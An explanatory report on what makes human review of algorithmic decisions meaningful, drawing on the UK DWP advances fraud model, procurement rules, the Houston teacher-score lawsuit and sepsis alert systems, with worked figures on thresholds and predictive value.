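# Human oversight of algorithmic decisions: what makes it meaningful or merely formal

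## How a model's score becomes a decision about a person

Human oversight of algorithmic decisions means having a person check software's assessments of other people. Welfare agencies, hospitals, employers and lenders all use it. The software is usually a decision-support system, which produces a score, ranking or recommendation, while a person formally makes the decision. This reviewer must approve, change or reject the output. Organisations use reviewers partly because European and British data protection law restricts solely automated decisions (those without meaningful human involvement), and partly because they expect a person to notice the software's errors.

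Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer actually considers the case and can change the outcome, and merely formal when the review exists on paper but outcomes stay as the system set them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, makes much the same distinction in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), where it says that meaningful involvement improves the decisions and anything less is a "symbolic gesture". The Supervisor also lists several flawed assumptions, including the belief that a system with a human supervisor involves no automated decision-making.

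### One claim, from data to appeal

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants wait for their first payment and can ask for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, and estimates that fraud and error accounted for between £0 and £60 million of that. A machine-learning model assesses requests before DWP pays the money. DWP describes the model in two documents titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, one an entry in the government's register of algorithmic tools and the other a fairness assessment (2025).

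When a claimant asks for an advance, the benefit system passes their claim data to the model. DWP has already chosen which characteristics of a claim the model uses and what it learned to predict, which is the recorded outcomes of past advances. "Fraud" therefore means, in effect, what the department's earlier checks recorded as fraud.

The model estimates the probability that her request is fraudulent. The department also chose what to predict, and it could instead have had the model estimate the chance of an innocent mistake or the hardship that a late payment would cause her.

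Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system flags a case as needing action. According to Counsel magazine, requests that score above the threshold go to DWP staff. A lower threshold stops more fraud but makes more honest claimants wait. If the woman's request scores below it and no other fraud control catches it, she typically gets her money the same day and nobody looks at the file. DWP writes in the register entry that humans make all payment decisions, yet in the same entry it measures delays against requests "approved automatically". These statements are consistent only if the first applies just to flagged requests.

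If a claimant scores above the threshold, an employee reviews the available information. DWP does not show the employee the score or reveal that a model sent the case, and it mixes a random selection of low-risk requests in with the high-risk ones. This guards against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to stop checking for such evidence, because the employee has no score to defer to. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove, gives a similar picture. It reports that after three years of inquiries the group could not prove that the algorithm made any decision about a claim's status. A drawback of the design is that an employee who does not know about the flag cannot ask what prompted it. The register entry also lists "N/A" for required training.

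The employee approves or declines the request. DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee refuses payment, so the person meant to catch the model's errors also determines what counts as one, and a mistaken refusal is recorded as a success. By this measure, flagged requests are fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in a random comparison sample. That ratio alone is not enough to calculate the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct), which also depends on the base rate (the share of all requests that are actually fraudulent). If staff refuse 2% of the comparison sample, they refuse about 6% of the flagged requests. If they refuse 20% of the sample, they refuse 58% of the flagged requests.

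The organisation then notifies the woman of the result and chooses what to tell her about the reasons and the model. DWP tells claimants in its privacy policy, in general terms, that artificial intelligence may process their data, but an employee who doesn't know about the model cannot tell her that it singled out her request.

She can appeal by the standard route, which has no separate process for the model, or ask again. The organisation decides who hears complaints and whether anyone counts them. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city judge who qualifies for welfare. Complaints there end up with the caseworker responsible for the case. The city's impact assessment contained no error figures, on the ground that errors were "so marginal that no number can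 be attached to it". Such a procedure may correct one case without anyone learning that the same fault affects many others.

In a ministerial answer on 22 October 2026 (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026), DWP denied using machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". Given the Advances model, that denial is true only if a fraud check before payment does not count as an investigation. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported the trial of a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, again with the assurance that staff will make all the decisions.

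### The gate and the switch

In ordinary speech, the employee who rules on an advance and the analyst who studies a year of referrals are both "humans in the loop." Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish such people by what happens if they do nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a gate. If the decision comes out anyway, but the person could have stopped or altered it, the person is a switch. A small change in the software can turn one into the other. For example, a gate becomes a switch if a system that used to wait for a human's approval now acts after thirty seconds unless the human objects.

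Approval at the gate determines only whether there will be a decision, not which one, so the gate can be a weaker safeguard than it looks, even though nothing happens without it. A clerk who approves four hundred recommendations a day, and would have approved any others, is necessary for every decision but has no influence on what is decided. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone in the position of a switch who is prepared to monitor the process and able to step in, so that risks fall substantially. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight more loosely, as supervision by at least one person who typically has authority to influence the system or its effects. Their definition can include a gatekeeper who thinks about the recommendations, but the clerk does not provide effective oversight on either account.

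In practice one person often does both jobs. A caseworker has to decide the claim and is also supposed to notice when the tool has gone wrong, and Baum and Laux warn that people who take part in a process may lose the distance they need to judge it. One of their remedies is to add a second, independent overseer elsewhere. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build a framework on this idea, in which a radiologist corrects one scan report, a developer watches for a decline in the model over many scans, and a compliance officer can order retraining. DWP's fairness assessment belongs with the slower oversight by developers and compliance officers. It led the department to decide to retrain the model, but this did not help anyone whom staff had wrongly refused that year.

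### What the person is there to do

Policymakers who require a human in algorithmic decisions seldom specify what that person should do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible roles. The roles most relevant to decisions about individuals amount to four tasks.

- Catching errors, including biased patterns that the system has picked up from its data.
- Using discretion where the output is sound in general and wrong for this person. The authors' example is a treatment-risk score that takes blood transfusions for granted, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness.
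- Answering for the result, legally or morally.
- Giving the person a hearing: offering reasons, listening to the reply, and treating the claimant as more than a data record.

The remaining roles are to take over in a breakdown, slow the process down, preserve a human job, link the system to its users, and serve as proof that somebody has done something about automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently play this last role. They also cite the critic Ben Green, who argues that oversight requirements often legitimise faulty systems without fixing them.

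A reviewer can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds when they did not reply. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of its findings were wrong when no human took part and 44% when one did. Cases were not assigned at random, so human involvement may not explain the whole difference. Even so, this is a large improvement in catching errors, though nearly half the findings were still wrong. Reading the file more carefully also does not give a hearing to someone who never saw the questionnaire.

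In the British figures, by contrast, claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have the model refer their request, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. On a charitable reading, reviewers were clearing older people whom the model had wrongly referred, though these people still went through an extra check and a wait, typically of a day. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, while staff refused referrals from both groups at about the same rate. Reviewers may decide every case correctly and still leave the burden of scrutiny as uneven as before. The IMA, which monitors EU citizens' rights in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model in August 2026 with *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). Relying partly on classified material, it was satisfied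 that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards are effective. That rules out direct use of nationality as the explanation for the gap in referrals, though other claim details can correlate with nationality.

Answering for the result is the task an organisation can most easily assign to someone unable to do it. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for a harm without having had the power to prevent it. Their examples include the destroyer USS John McCain, on which ten sailors died in a 2017 collision after confusion over a new navigation system. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide and later installed a modified version of the system across its destroyers.

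### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. From this they derive four conditions that are necessary for a reviewer to be able to do the job properly.

Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, describes British councils where a claimant's risk score determines how much evidence the council demands, from copies of documents to home visits. If an officer believes a score is wrong but the software offers no way to lower it, the home visit will still take place, however attentive the officer is.

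Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and how to avert it. De Troya and colleagues work through a hypothetical scenario, prompted by an ombudsman's researcher, in which Avola draws on out-of-date personal records. The caseworker makes the final decision but sees nothing to suggest that the records are out of date, so an eligible person loses the benefit even though nobody was malicious or lazy.

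Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying focused on the work. Sterz and colleagues describe an employee who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk while giving due regard to other interests. For example, a personnel manager may have to prevent unfairness in a hiring tool and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager always has a reason to leave the tool's ranking unchanged.

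Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If they are right, an organisation that uses an overseer as a liability sponge is blaming someone who is not responsible, because that person lacks power or knowledge. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash, which suggests that overseers feel this lack themselves. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one.

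All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough. Employers can influence all four. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies them to the design of reviewers' work and screens, on the reasoning that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely. But the conditions describe what a reviewer is equipped to do, and a well-equipped reviewer may still change nothing. Gaube and colleagues therefore judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

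The override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change, is an obvious measure to start with. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a comparison of six American systems, uses the documented frequency of such rejections to decide whether oversight is merely nominal. The rate is a sensible starting point, but it can mislead. Suppose a system marks 1,000 claims for refusal, 200 of them wrongly. Reviewers overturn 50, of which 40 were wrongly marked. The override rate is 5%, while the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that reviewers correct, is 20%. Ten claims that should have been refused are approved, and 160 people still lose money that the state owes them. For those people, it matters which decisions would have been different if the system's output had taken effect without review, and whether they would have been worse.

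## What the purchase and the contract settle in advance

Before the first case arrives, an organisation that buys a decision-support system has already settled much of what its reviewers can do. The purchase usually runs from a business case through a specification and a tender to a contract and an acceptance test. American federal agencies follow two April 2025 memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers buying AI, and its companion, M-25-21, covers using it. European public bodies can add the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to their contracts. These clauses are a voluntary template for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk.

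In M-25-22, OMB tells agencies to assemble a team for each purchase and suggests including officials who know about acquisition, security, privacy, civil rights, budgets and law. The list doesn't include the staff who will review the outputs. OMB mentions user feedback only for the period after the contract starts, as something agencies should consider.

### The business case

In the business case, managers explain why they want the system and what they expect to gain. For AI with serious effects on people, OMB requires an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the existing process and includes any expected savings. The assessment does not have to include how much time a reviewer will have for each case, although a savings forecast often determines it.

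Suppose 60 caseworkers, each with 1,500 hours a year for casework, handle 120,000 claims a year, which gives them 45 minutes per claim. The business case for a scoring system assumes that 20 caseworkers will be enough, and the finance department removes the other 40 salaries from next year's budget. That leaves 15 minutes per claim, even if the contract requires careful review. Suppose also that a reviewer needs 10 minutes to confirm an output but 45 to reject one, because a rejection means gathering evidence and writing reasons. Reviewers can then reject at most one output in seven. If the system is wrong more often than that, they cannot correct all its errors even if they recognise every one. Anyone can later use the business case to calculate whether the organisation left reviewers enough time to disagree. Acquisition records have already become an issue in litigation against the American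 insurer UnitedHealth.

Agencies sometimes cut staff before they buy a system. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, 2026). He was talking about AI agents that do IT work, and he wanted strict limits on their access. A benefits office that had lost its caseworkers would have the same difficulty.

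### The specification and the tender

In the specification, the buyer describes what the system is for. Vendors often describe their products as "decision support", and that label can determine which safeguards apply. OMB's minimum safeguards cover only "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. An agency can take a system out of this category by concluding that its output merely informs the decision, but not by adding a reviewer, since OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

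In federal hiring, for example, OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for pre-employment screening. Yet in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Whether that is right depends on how much weight hiring managers give the output. Under M-25-22, an agency is to make an initial classification before anyone can know this, while it is still drawing up its requirements. The two memoranda also define the category differently. In M-25-22 the output must be "the primary basis", which would exclude a score that counts equally with an interview. The agency's chief AI officer can revisit the classification at any time, so an agency could check its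 initial classification against a year of actual decisions.

The European template defines the system's intended purpose partly by the supplier's instructions and sales materials. That purpose sets the scope of the supplier's risk assessment, so a supplier who sells a tool as advisory will mainly assess the risks of using it that way. The template partly makes up for this by extending the assessment to misuse the supplier could reasonably foresee.

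Bidders then price what the buyer has asked for. A right to see logs or recalculate a score is likely to cost less while vendors are competing than after the organisation depends on one of them. OMB tells agencies to disclose a planned high-impact use in the tender where practicable, and to test the proposed products before choosing. But the Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors have trouble working out when in a purchase to do the risk and impact assessments. An agency that does them after signing the contract may learn what its reviewers need too late to bargain for it.

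### The contract and the acceptance test

The European template requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These requirements cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. The template does not ensure that reviewers have enough time. The supplier only has to manage risks that better design or technical information can reduce, which excludes understaffing.

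Access to reasons and records is weaker. The clause requiring the supplier to help explain a decision to the person affected is optional, as is the clause giving the buyer real-time access to logs, the automatic records of what the system did. Without the second clause, the template guarantees the buyer the logs themselves only when the contract ends, although the supplier must prove on request that it is complying. The logging clause also focuses on risks and major changes to the system, so a buyer who wants records of how long reviewers spent on each case and what they changed should specify them separately.

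The template gives the buyer no right to change the threshold. A reviewer who sees that the system flags too many harmless cases can reject those flags one by one, but if only the vendor can change the threshold, the system will keep producing them. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year or after a substantial modification, and may publish the conclusions. The buyer pays the auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, also pays the supplier a reasonable fee, so a small council may never be able to afford an audit.

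OMB's contract terms are mostly about testing. They apply to tenders issued since the end of September 2025 and to renewals of older contracts. The agency must be able to monitor the system regularly, for example every quarter, and to evaluate it on data that the vendor cannot see. The vendor may not prohibit the agency from sharing test results internally, which could help a reviewer but not a claimant.

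Some contracts also pay by results. OMB encourages this but warns agencies to check that the metrics match the outcomes they want. For a fraud system, the obvious metric is money saved. If a vendor received 10% of the payments an agency stopped, it would earn $200 from a wrongly refused $2,000 claim unless someone corrected the mistake. The vendor may never handle an individual case, but it can influence decisions because it designs the reviewer's screen and often supplies the training. Paying only for refusals that survive an appeal would be better, though many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

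The acceptance test is the buyer's last chance to refuse the system at low cost. OMB requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deploying it, even if they have no access to the code and can only send it queries and observe the answers. Under the European template, the supplier tests the system, in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks, and delivery takes place when the supplier announces that the system meets the agreed conditions. Neither expressly requires the buyer to check whether its staff can spot a wrong output in the 15 minutes they have for each claim. A buyer could add this check by giving future reviewers a sample that contains known errors.

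### The Houston teachers' scores

The Houston Independent School District in Texas bought scores that it could not check. From 2011 to 2015 it appraised teachers partly with EVAAS, software licensed from the company SAS. EVAAS compares the growth in test results among a teacher's students with the statewide average. Dividing the difference by a measure of its statistical uncertainty gives a score that places the teacher in one of five bands, the lowest for scores below −2. The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, sued over dismissals based on low scores. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes what the district had and had not bought.

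SAS treated its algorithms and code as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it neither verified the scores nor hired anyone to verify them. It also told teachers that it would not correct a mistake in one teacher's score by recalculating that score alone, because SAS could only rerun the analysis for the whole district. The district would have to pay for the analysis again, and the new run might change every other teacher's result. The terms of the purchase thus settled in advance that a known error would not be promptly corrected.

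Texas law gave teachers facing dismissal a hearing before a human officer, where they could see the evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The district argued that the score was only one factor the officer might consider, but Judge Stephen Smith replied that it "beggars belief" that any officer could freely disregard it. The district had set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, judged principals on progress towards that goal, and made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts. The union also alleged that supervisors had to bring their ratings of classroom instruction into line with the scores, which would mean that part of the human judgement in the appraisal merely repeated the score. The district denied this, and the judge left the dispute open.

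The legal question was whether the teachers received due process, which the Fourteenth Amendment requires before a state takes someone's property, including a protected job. A teacher must learn the reason for dismissal in enough detail to show any error in it. Smith relied on *Banks*, a 1982 case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the samples had been destroyed. The appeals court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. Houston's teachers likewise had general descriptions of EVAAS and lists of their students, but could not reproduce their scores. Even the union's expert, who had far more access to the code, could not. The district objected that nobody has a right to replicate a score to the last decimal point. Smith answered that a hundredth of a point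 could move a teacher into a different band.

The ruling of 4 May 2017 decided the district's request for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. Smith refused it on the due process claim, which could then proceed to trial, and granted it on all the others. One of those was the claim that the scores had no rational connection with effective teaching, which failed because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The due process claim concerned whether teachers could check SAS's calculation, and did not depend on whether a correctly calculated score measures good teaching.

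The parties settled that October, more than a year after the district had ended its contract with SAS. Ravitch (2017), in *Good news VAM is dead in Houston*, reprinted the union's announcement. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge those scores. It also agreed to set up a consultation panel on appraisals and pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to AFT, the national teachers' union. Because of the settlement, there was no trial, and Smith's opinion does not bind other courts.

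### The vendors' case

SAS had a serious interest in secrecy because a rival who could read its algorithms could copy its product. The district argued that the constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business, and Smith himself called such secrecy understandable. Vendors of fraud detection can also argue that claimants who knew the rules would evade them. Demanding terms may also attract fewer bidders for public contracts. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, made a new AI contract clause mandatory on 19 October 2026. Will reports in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that an industry group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, warned that parts of the clause could make it harder for companies to participate in the public market. Much of the argument over the clause, however, has been about data and political bias.

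A buyer can inspect a system without publishing it. An independent auditor can work in confidence, and an agency can test a product on hidden data without seeing the code. This addresses the worry about rivals, but only part of the teachers' concern. An audit can show that a method generally works, but a teacher with a score of −2.01 needs to know whether somebody entered her students' results correctly. For that, the buyer needs a right to have one person's score recalculated from corrected data at a price fixed in advance. Where a vendor refuses, Smith's solution was to leave its secrets alone and stop the public body from using the scores for high-stakes decisions. A school district could still use them to decide where to offer extra training.

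Suppliers can also defend fixed settings. A supplier tests its system at a particular threshold, and a customer who changes it makes the published accuracy figures unreliable and may blame the supplier for the errors. The European template gives this argument some support, since the supplier must test against thresholds defined in advance and repeat its conformity assessment after substantially modifying the system. However, the template does not count a change as substantial if the supplier foresaw it in the original assessment. The parties could therefore have the supplier test a range of thresholds and let the buyer choose within that range. The public body should decide how many honest claimants to delay to stop one more fraud, a question on which the supplier has no special expertise.

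### Whether the clauses change practice

M-25-22 requires contracts to comply with M-25-21 and adds no human oversight requirement of its own. Under M-25-21, agencies must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", but OMB does not define "suitable". Agencies must also train and assess the people who operate the system, and give those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". They must provide a fail-safe only when practicable. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a specific system by finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

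Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. When FedScoop asked 28 of them, some had met the requirements, some had reclassified their systems, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Some of the reclassifications may have been honest corrections, but they free an agency from the safeguards without changing what its reviewers do. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security allowed its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

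European buyers can leave out the EU's model clauses for AI procurement. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update minor and complains that the official commentary barely explains how to put the clauses into practice.

No published study appears to compare reviewers' decisions under contracts with and without such terms. The Houston district changed its practice after a lawsuit, so its case does not show whether a better contract would have been enough. American agencies are not well placed to find out either. *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements* (Lyskawa, 2026), which summarises the findings of Congress's auditor, reports that agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024 but do not systematically collect lessons from what they buy.

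## Thresholds, default outcomes and alert settings

After an organization buys a system, somebody has to set the score at which it alerts staff. This threshold determines how many flags reach a reviewer and how many of them are false alarms. At the University of Michigan's hospital, software warns staff about possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the hospital's operations committee set the threshold at 6 on a scale of 0 to 100, within the vendor's suggested range of 5 to 8.

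### From score to flag

The system flags each case that scores at or above the threshold. The scores of sound and wrong claims usually overlap, so no threshold separates them completely.

Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that a system flags at a given threshold, and specificity is the share of sound claims that it leaves unflagged. A reviewer looking at a flagged claim, however, needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on the base rate as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

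Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 (2%) are wrong and 98,000 are sound. A system with a sensitivity of 80% flags 1,600 of the wrong claims and misses 400. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 10% of the sound claims, or 9,800. Reviewers therefore receive 11,400 flags, of which only 14% are correct. The share is low because sound claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a 10% error rate among sound claims produces most of the flags.

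The agency could set a stricter threshold instead:

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Correct flags | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| False flags | 9,800 | 2,940 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 29% |
| Wrong claims missed | 400 | 800 |

The general formula follows from the same steps. Write p for the base rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. Correct flags make up ps of all claims and false flags make up (1 − p)(1 − c), so:

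positive predictive value = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

At the lenient threshold this is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%. Using odds is quicker and gives the same answer. Before the model is run, the odds that a claim is wrong are 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by s / (1 − c). This factor is 8 at the lenient threshold, giving odds of 8 to 49, and 20 at the strict one, giving 20 to 49.

If 10% of claims were wrong, 47% of the same software's flags would be correct at the lenient threshold. A vendor's figure from one customer therefore may not hold for another. The share of correct flags can also fall over time at a single agency if fewer people make wrong claims.

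Moving from the strict threshold to the lenient one catches 400 more wrong claims and flags 6,860 more sound ones, about 17 for each extra wrong claim. That may be reasonable if a flag means that someone spends two minutes on the file. It is much harder to defend if the agency stops the payment until someone reviews the file.

Reviewers can correct only some of the errors. With enough time they can clear all 9,800 false flags, but they never see the 400 wrong claims that scored too low unless the agency also sends them a sample of unflagged claims. At the lenient threshold, a reviewer who cleared every flag unread would be right 86% of the time, so experience could teach reviewers to clear flags without reading them.

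### Colour bands

Some systems, including some hiring tools, show the reviewer a colour instead of a score. If the agency used both of its thresholds this way, claims above the strict one would be red, those between the two amber, and the rest green.

The red band would hold 4,140 claims, of which 29% are wrong. The amber band would hold the 7,260 claims that only the lenient threshold flags, of which 400 (about one in 18) are wrong. The green band would hold 88,600 claims, of which fewer than one in 200 are wrong. Most red claims and almost 95% of amber claims are therefore sound, even though red suggests a problem and amber suggests a halfway point.

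Colour bands also hide how close a claim was to the threshold. Two claims with almost the same score can get different colours, while two at opposite ends of the amber band look identical. The agency could print the share of wrong claims next to each colour to help reviewers judge how likely a claim is to be wrong.

### What happens if nobody acts

Every system has a default outcome, which is what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Suppose the agency's reviewers fail to reach 10% of the 11,400 flags before a deadline. Of those 1,140 claims, 160 are wrong and 980 are sound, assuming the backlog is typical of the flags as a whole. If the software pays them all at the deadline, the agency pays 160 wrong claims. If it refuses them all, 980 people lose money they are owed because nobody reviewed their claims in time. The agency could also hold the claims until somebody reads them, but that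 would leave 980 people waiting, which may be little better than a refusal for someone with no savings if the wait is long.

The default also determines whether the reviewer is what Baum and Laux call a gate or a switch, even though her job description would be the same in both cases.

Defaults also determine what happens when the person under review doesn't respond. Michigan's MIDAS system treated an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a fraud finding. The state could instead have had the system send every unanswered questionnaire to an employee, who would have tried to phone the person.

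A preselected outcome is a milder kind of default. The form opens with the system's recommendation already ticked, and the reviewer only has to press "submit" to agree. This saves time when the recommendation is right, but the agency cannot tell a claim the reviewer studied and agreed with from one she never read, because both leave the same record. A blank form at least requires her to choose, although she can still choose carelessly.

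The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, warns doctors and nurses about possible sepsis without preselecting a response. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 of its users at a community hospital for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. A doctor can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. Without the pause, a doctor waiting for a blood test would have to guess or ignore the alert. Staff don't have to respond, and if nobody does, the patient gets the care they would have given anyway.

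### Judging before or after seeing the score

A reviewer can form a view of the case before or after seeing the system's output. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) draws on Baum and Laux to explain why the order might matter. Comparing the reviewer's judgement with the system's can reveal mistakes in either if the two were reached independently, but a reviewer who bases her judgement partly on the system's output loses some of the independence she needs to assess it. This argument is theoretical, and the paper's own study, which followed eight university tutors who checked an AI learning assistant's chats with students, did not compare different orders.

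An organisation that wants an independent view can have the reviewer record a provisional decision, then show her the score and let her revise it. The organisation can then see how often the score changed a decision and, once the facts are known, whether the changes were improvements. This takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through the whole file before the software helps her. DWP gets an independent view in less time by hiding the score altogether.

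Alerts make the first approach difficult. An alert is useful because the doctor may not have thought of sepsis, so it has to come before she considers the question. A hospital could still hold back the details until she had examined the patient. The TREWS page instead lists the measurements behind each alert, with stars next to the most important ones.

The doctors in Henry and colleagues' interviews said that an alert might make them consider another diagnosis but did not sway them, and that they trusted their own judgement when they disagreed with it. This is weak evidence of how alerts affect them, since people often cannot tell what influenced them. Some of these doctors also worried about colleagues who would let the tool decide and "stop assessing".

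### How an alert reaches someone

An alert can be interruptive or passive. An interruptive alert, such as a pop-up window, breaks into what the user is doing. A passive alert, such as an icon beside the patient's name, is noticed only if the user looks at it. The strongest interruption is a hard stop, which prevents the user from continuing without responding. However, the user may click whatever closes the window fastest, and in an emergency a hard stop can delay the treatment the doctor is trying to order.

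Before TREWS, the community hospital used a simple rule that produced a pop-up when a patient met certain criteria for inflammation and organ damage. One doctor called it "irritating" because it prompted doctors to order the same blood test each time anyone opened the patient's chart, even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. The hospital switched the rule off when it introduced TREWS, which uses an icon instead. At the doctors' request, TREWS sends an alert only after a sign of organ damage appears. The doctors wanted to check warnings at the bedside, and a very early warning gave them nothing to check. As a result, some warnings come later than they could.

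Someone also has to choose who receives each alert. If an alert goes to everyone on a ward, each person may assume that someone else has dealt with it. TREWS lets a nurse look at an alert first and pass it to a doctor if the patient seems to be getting worse.

Poorly chosen alert settings contribute to alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts as they become more frequent and more often wrong. Henry and colleagues note that with most systems, either users respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts or the hospital has to employ dedicated staff. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the alerts from a widely used sepsis model in 2023. By contrast, clinicians at five hospitals recorded an evaluation for 89% of the 31,591 alerts from TREWS over two years, 73% of them within three hours.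 But they were less likely to respond promptly when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

These response rates do not measure whether the responses were right. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated, so they rejected or left open most of those alerts. At the invented agency's lenient threshold, a perfect reviewer would dismiss 86% of flags. A high dismissal rate may therefore mean that reviewers are careless, or that they are careful and the system is often wrong. A hospital has to check what happened to the patients to find out which. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 71% of the TREWS patients who met the researchers' definition of it and whose alerts had been evaluated. Some of the other 29% may not yet have looked ill, but a hospital should check those cases for mistakes.

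### The Epic model and TREWS

Hundreds of American hospitals have used a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, an electronic health record software company. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan team tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They used the records to identify which patients had developed sepsis, then compared this with the scores the model had produced every 15 minutes. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis.

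The team also found that only 183 of the patients the model correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in good time. Its alerts could therefore have given doctors useful new information in about one of every 38 flagged stays.

TREWS looks much better on the same measures. Its figures come from 469,419 visits and stays at five hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington, where staff used it between 2018 and 2020.

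| | Epic model, version 1 | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Visits or stays | 38,455 | 469,419 |
| Share with sepsis | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Share flagged | 18% | 6.7% |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 82% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 12% | 25% |

A different threshold alone could not produce this gap. Raising a system's threshold usually makes a larger share of its flags correct but causes it to miss more cases, and lowering the threshold does the reverse. TREWS caught more cases and raised fewer false alarms, even though sepsis was rarer among its patients, which makes a high positive predictive value harder to achieve.

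But the two studies used different definitions of sepsis and different kinds of patients. The TREWS figure also does not appear to exclude alerts that came after a patient already met the definition, which can make a large difference. Kamran and colleagues found that the Epic model's sensitivity at Michigan was 79% if they counted every score up to discharge, and 38% if they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria. On the first count, the model's sensitivity was close to that of TREWS, although only 16% of its flags were correct.

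Epic had reported better results than the Michigan team did. A team member explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise about who had sepsis and when it began.

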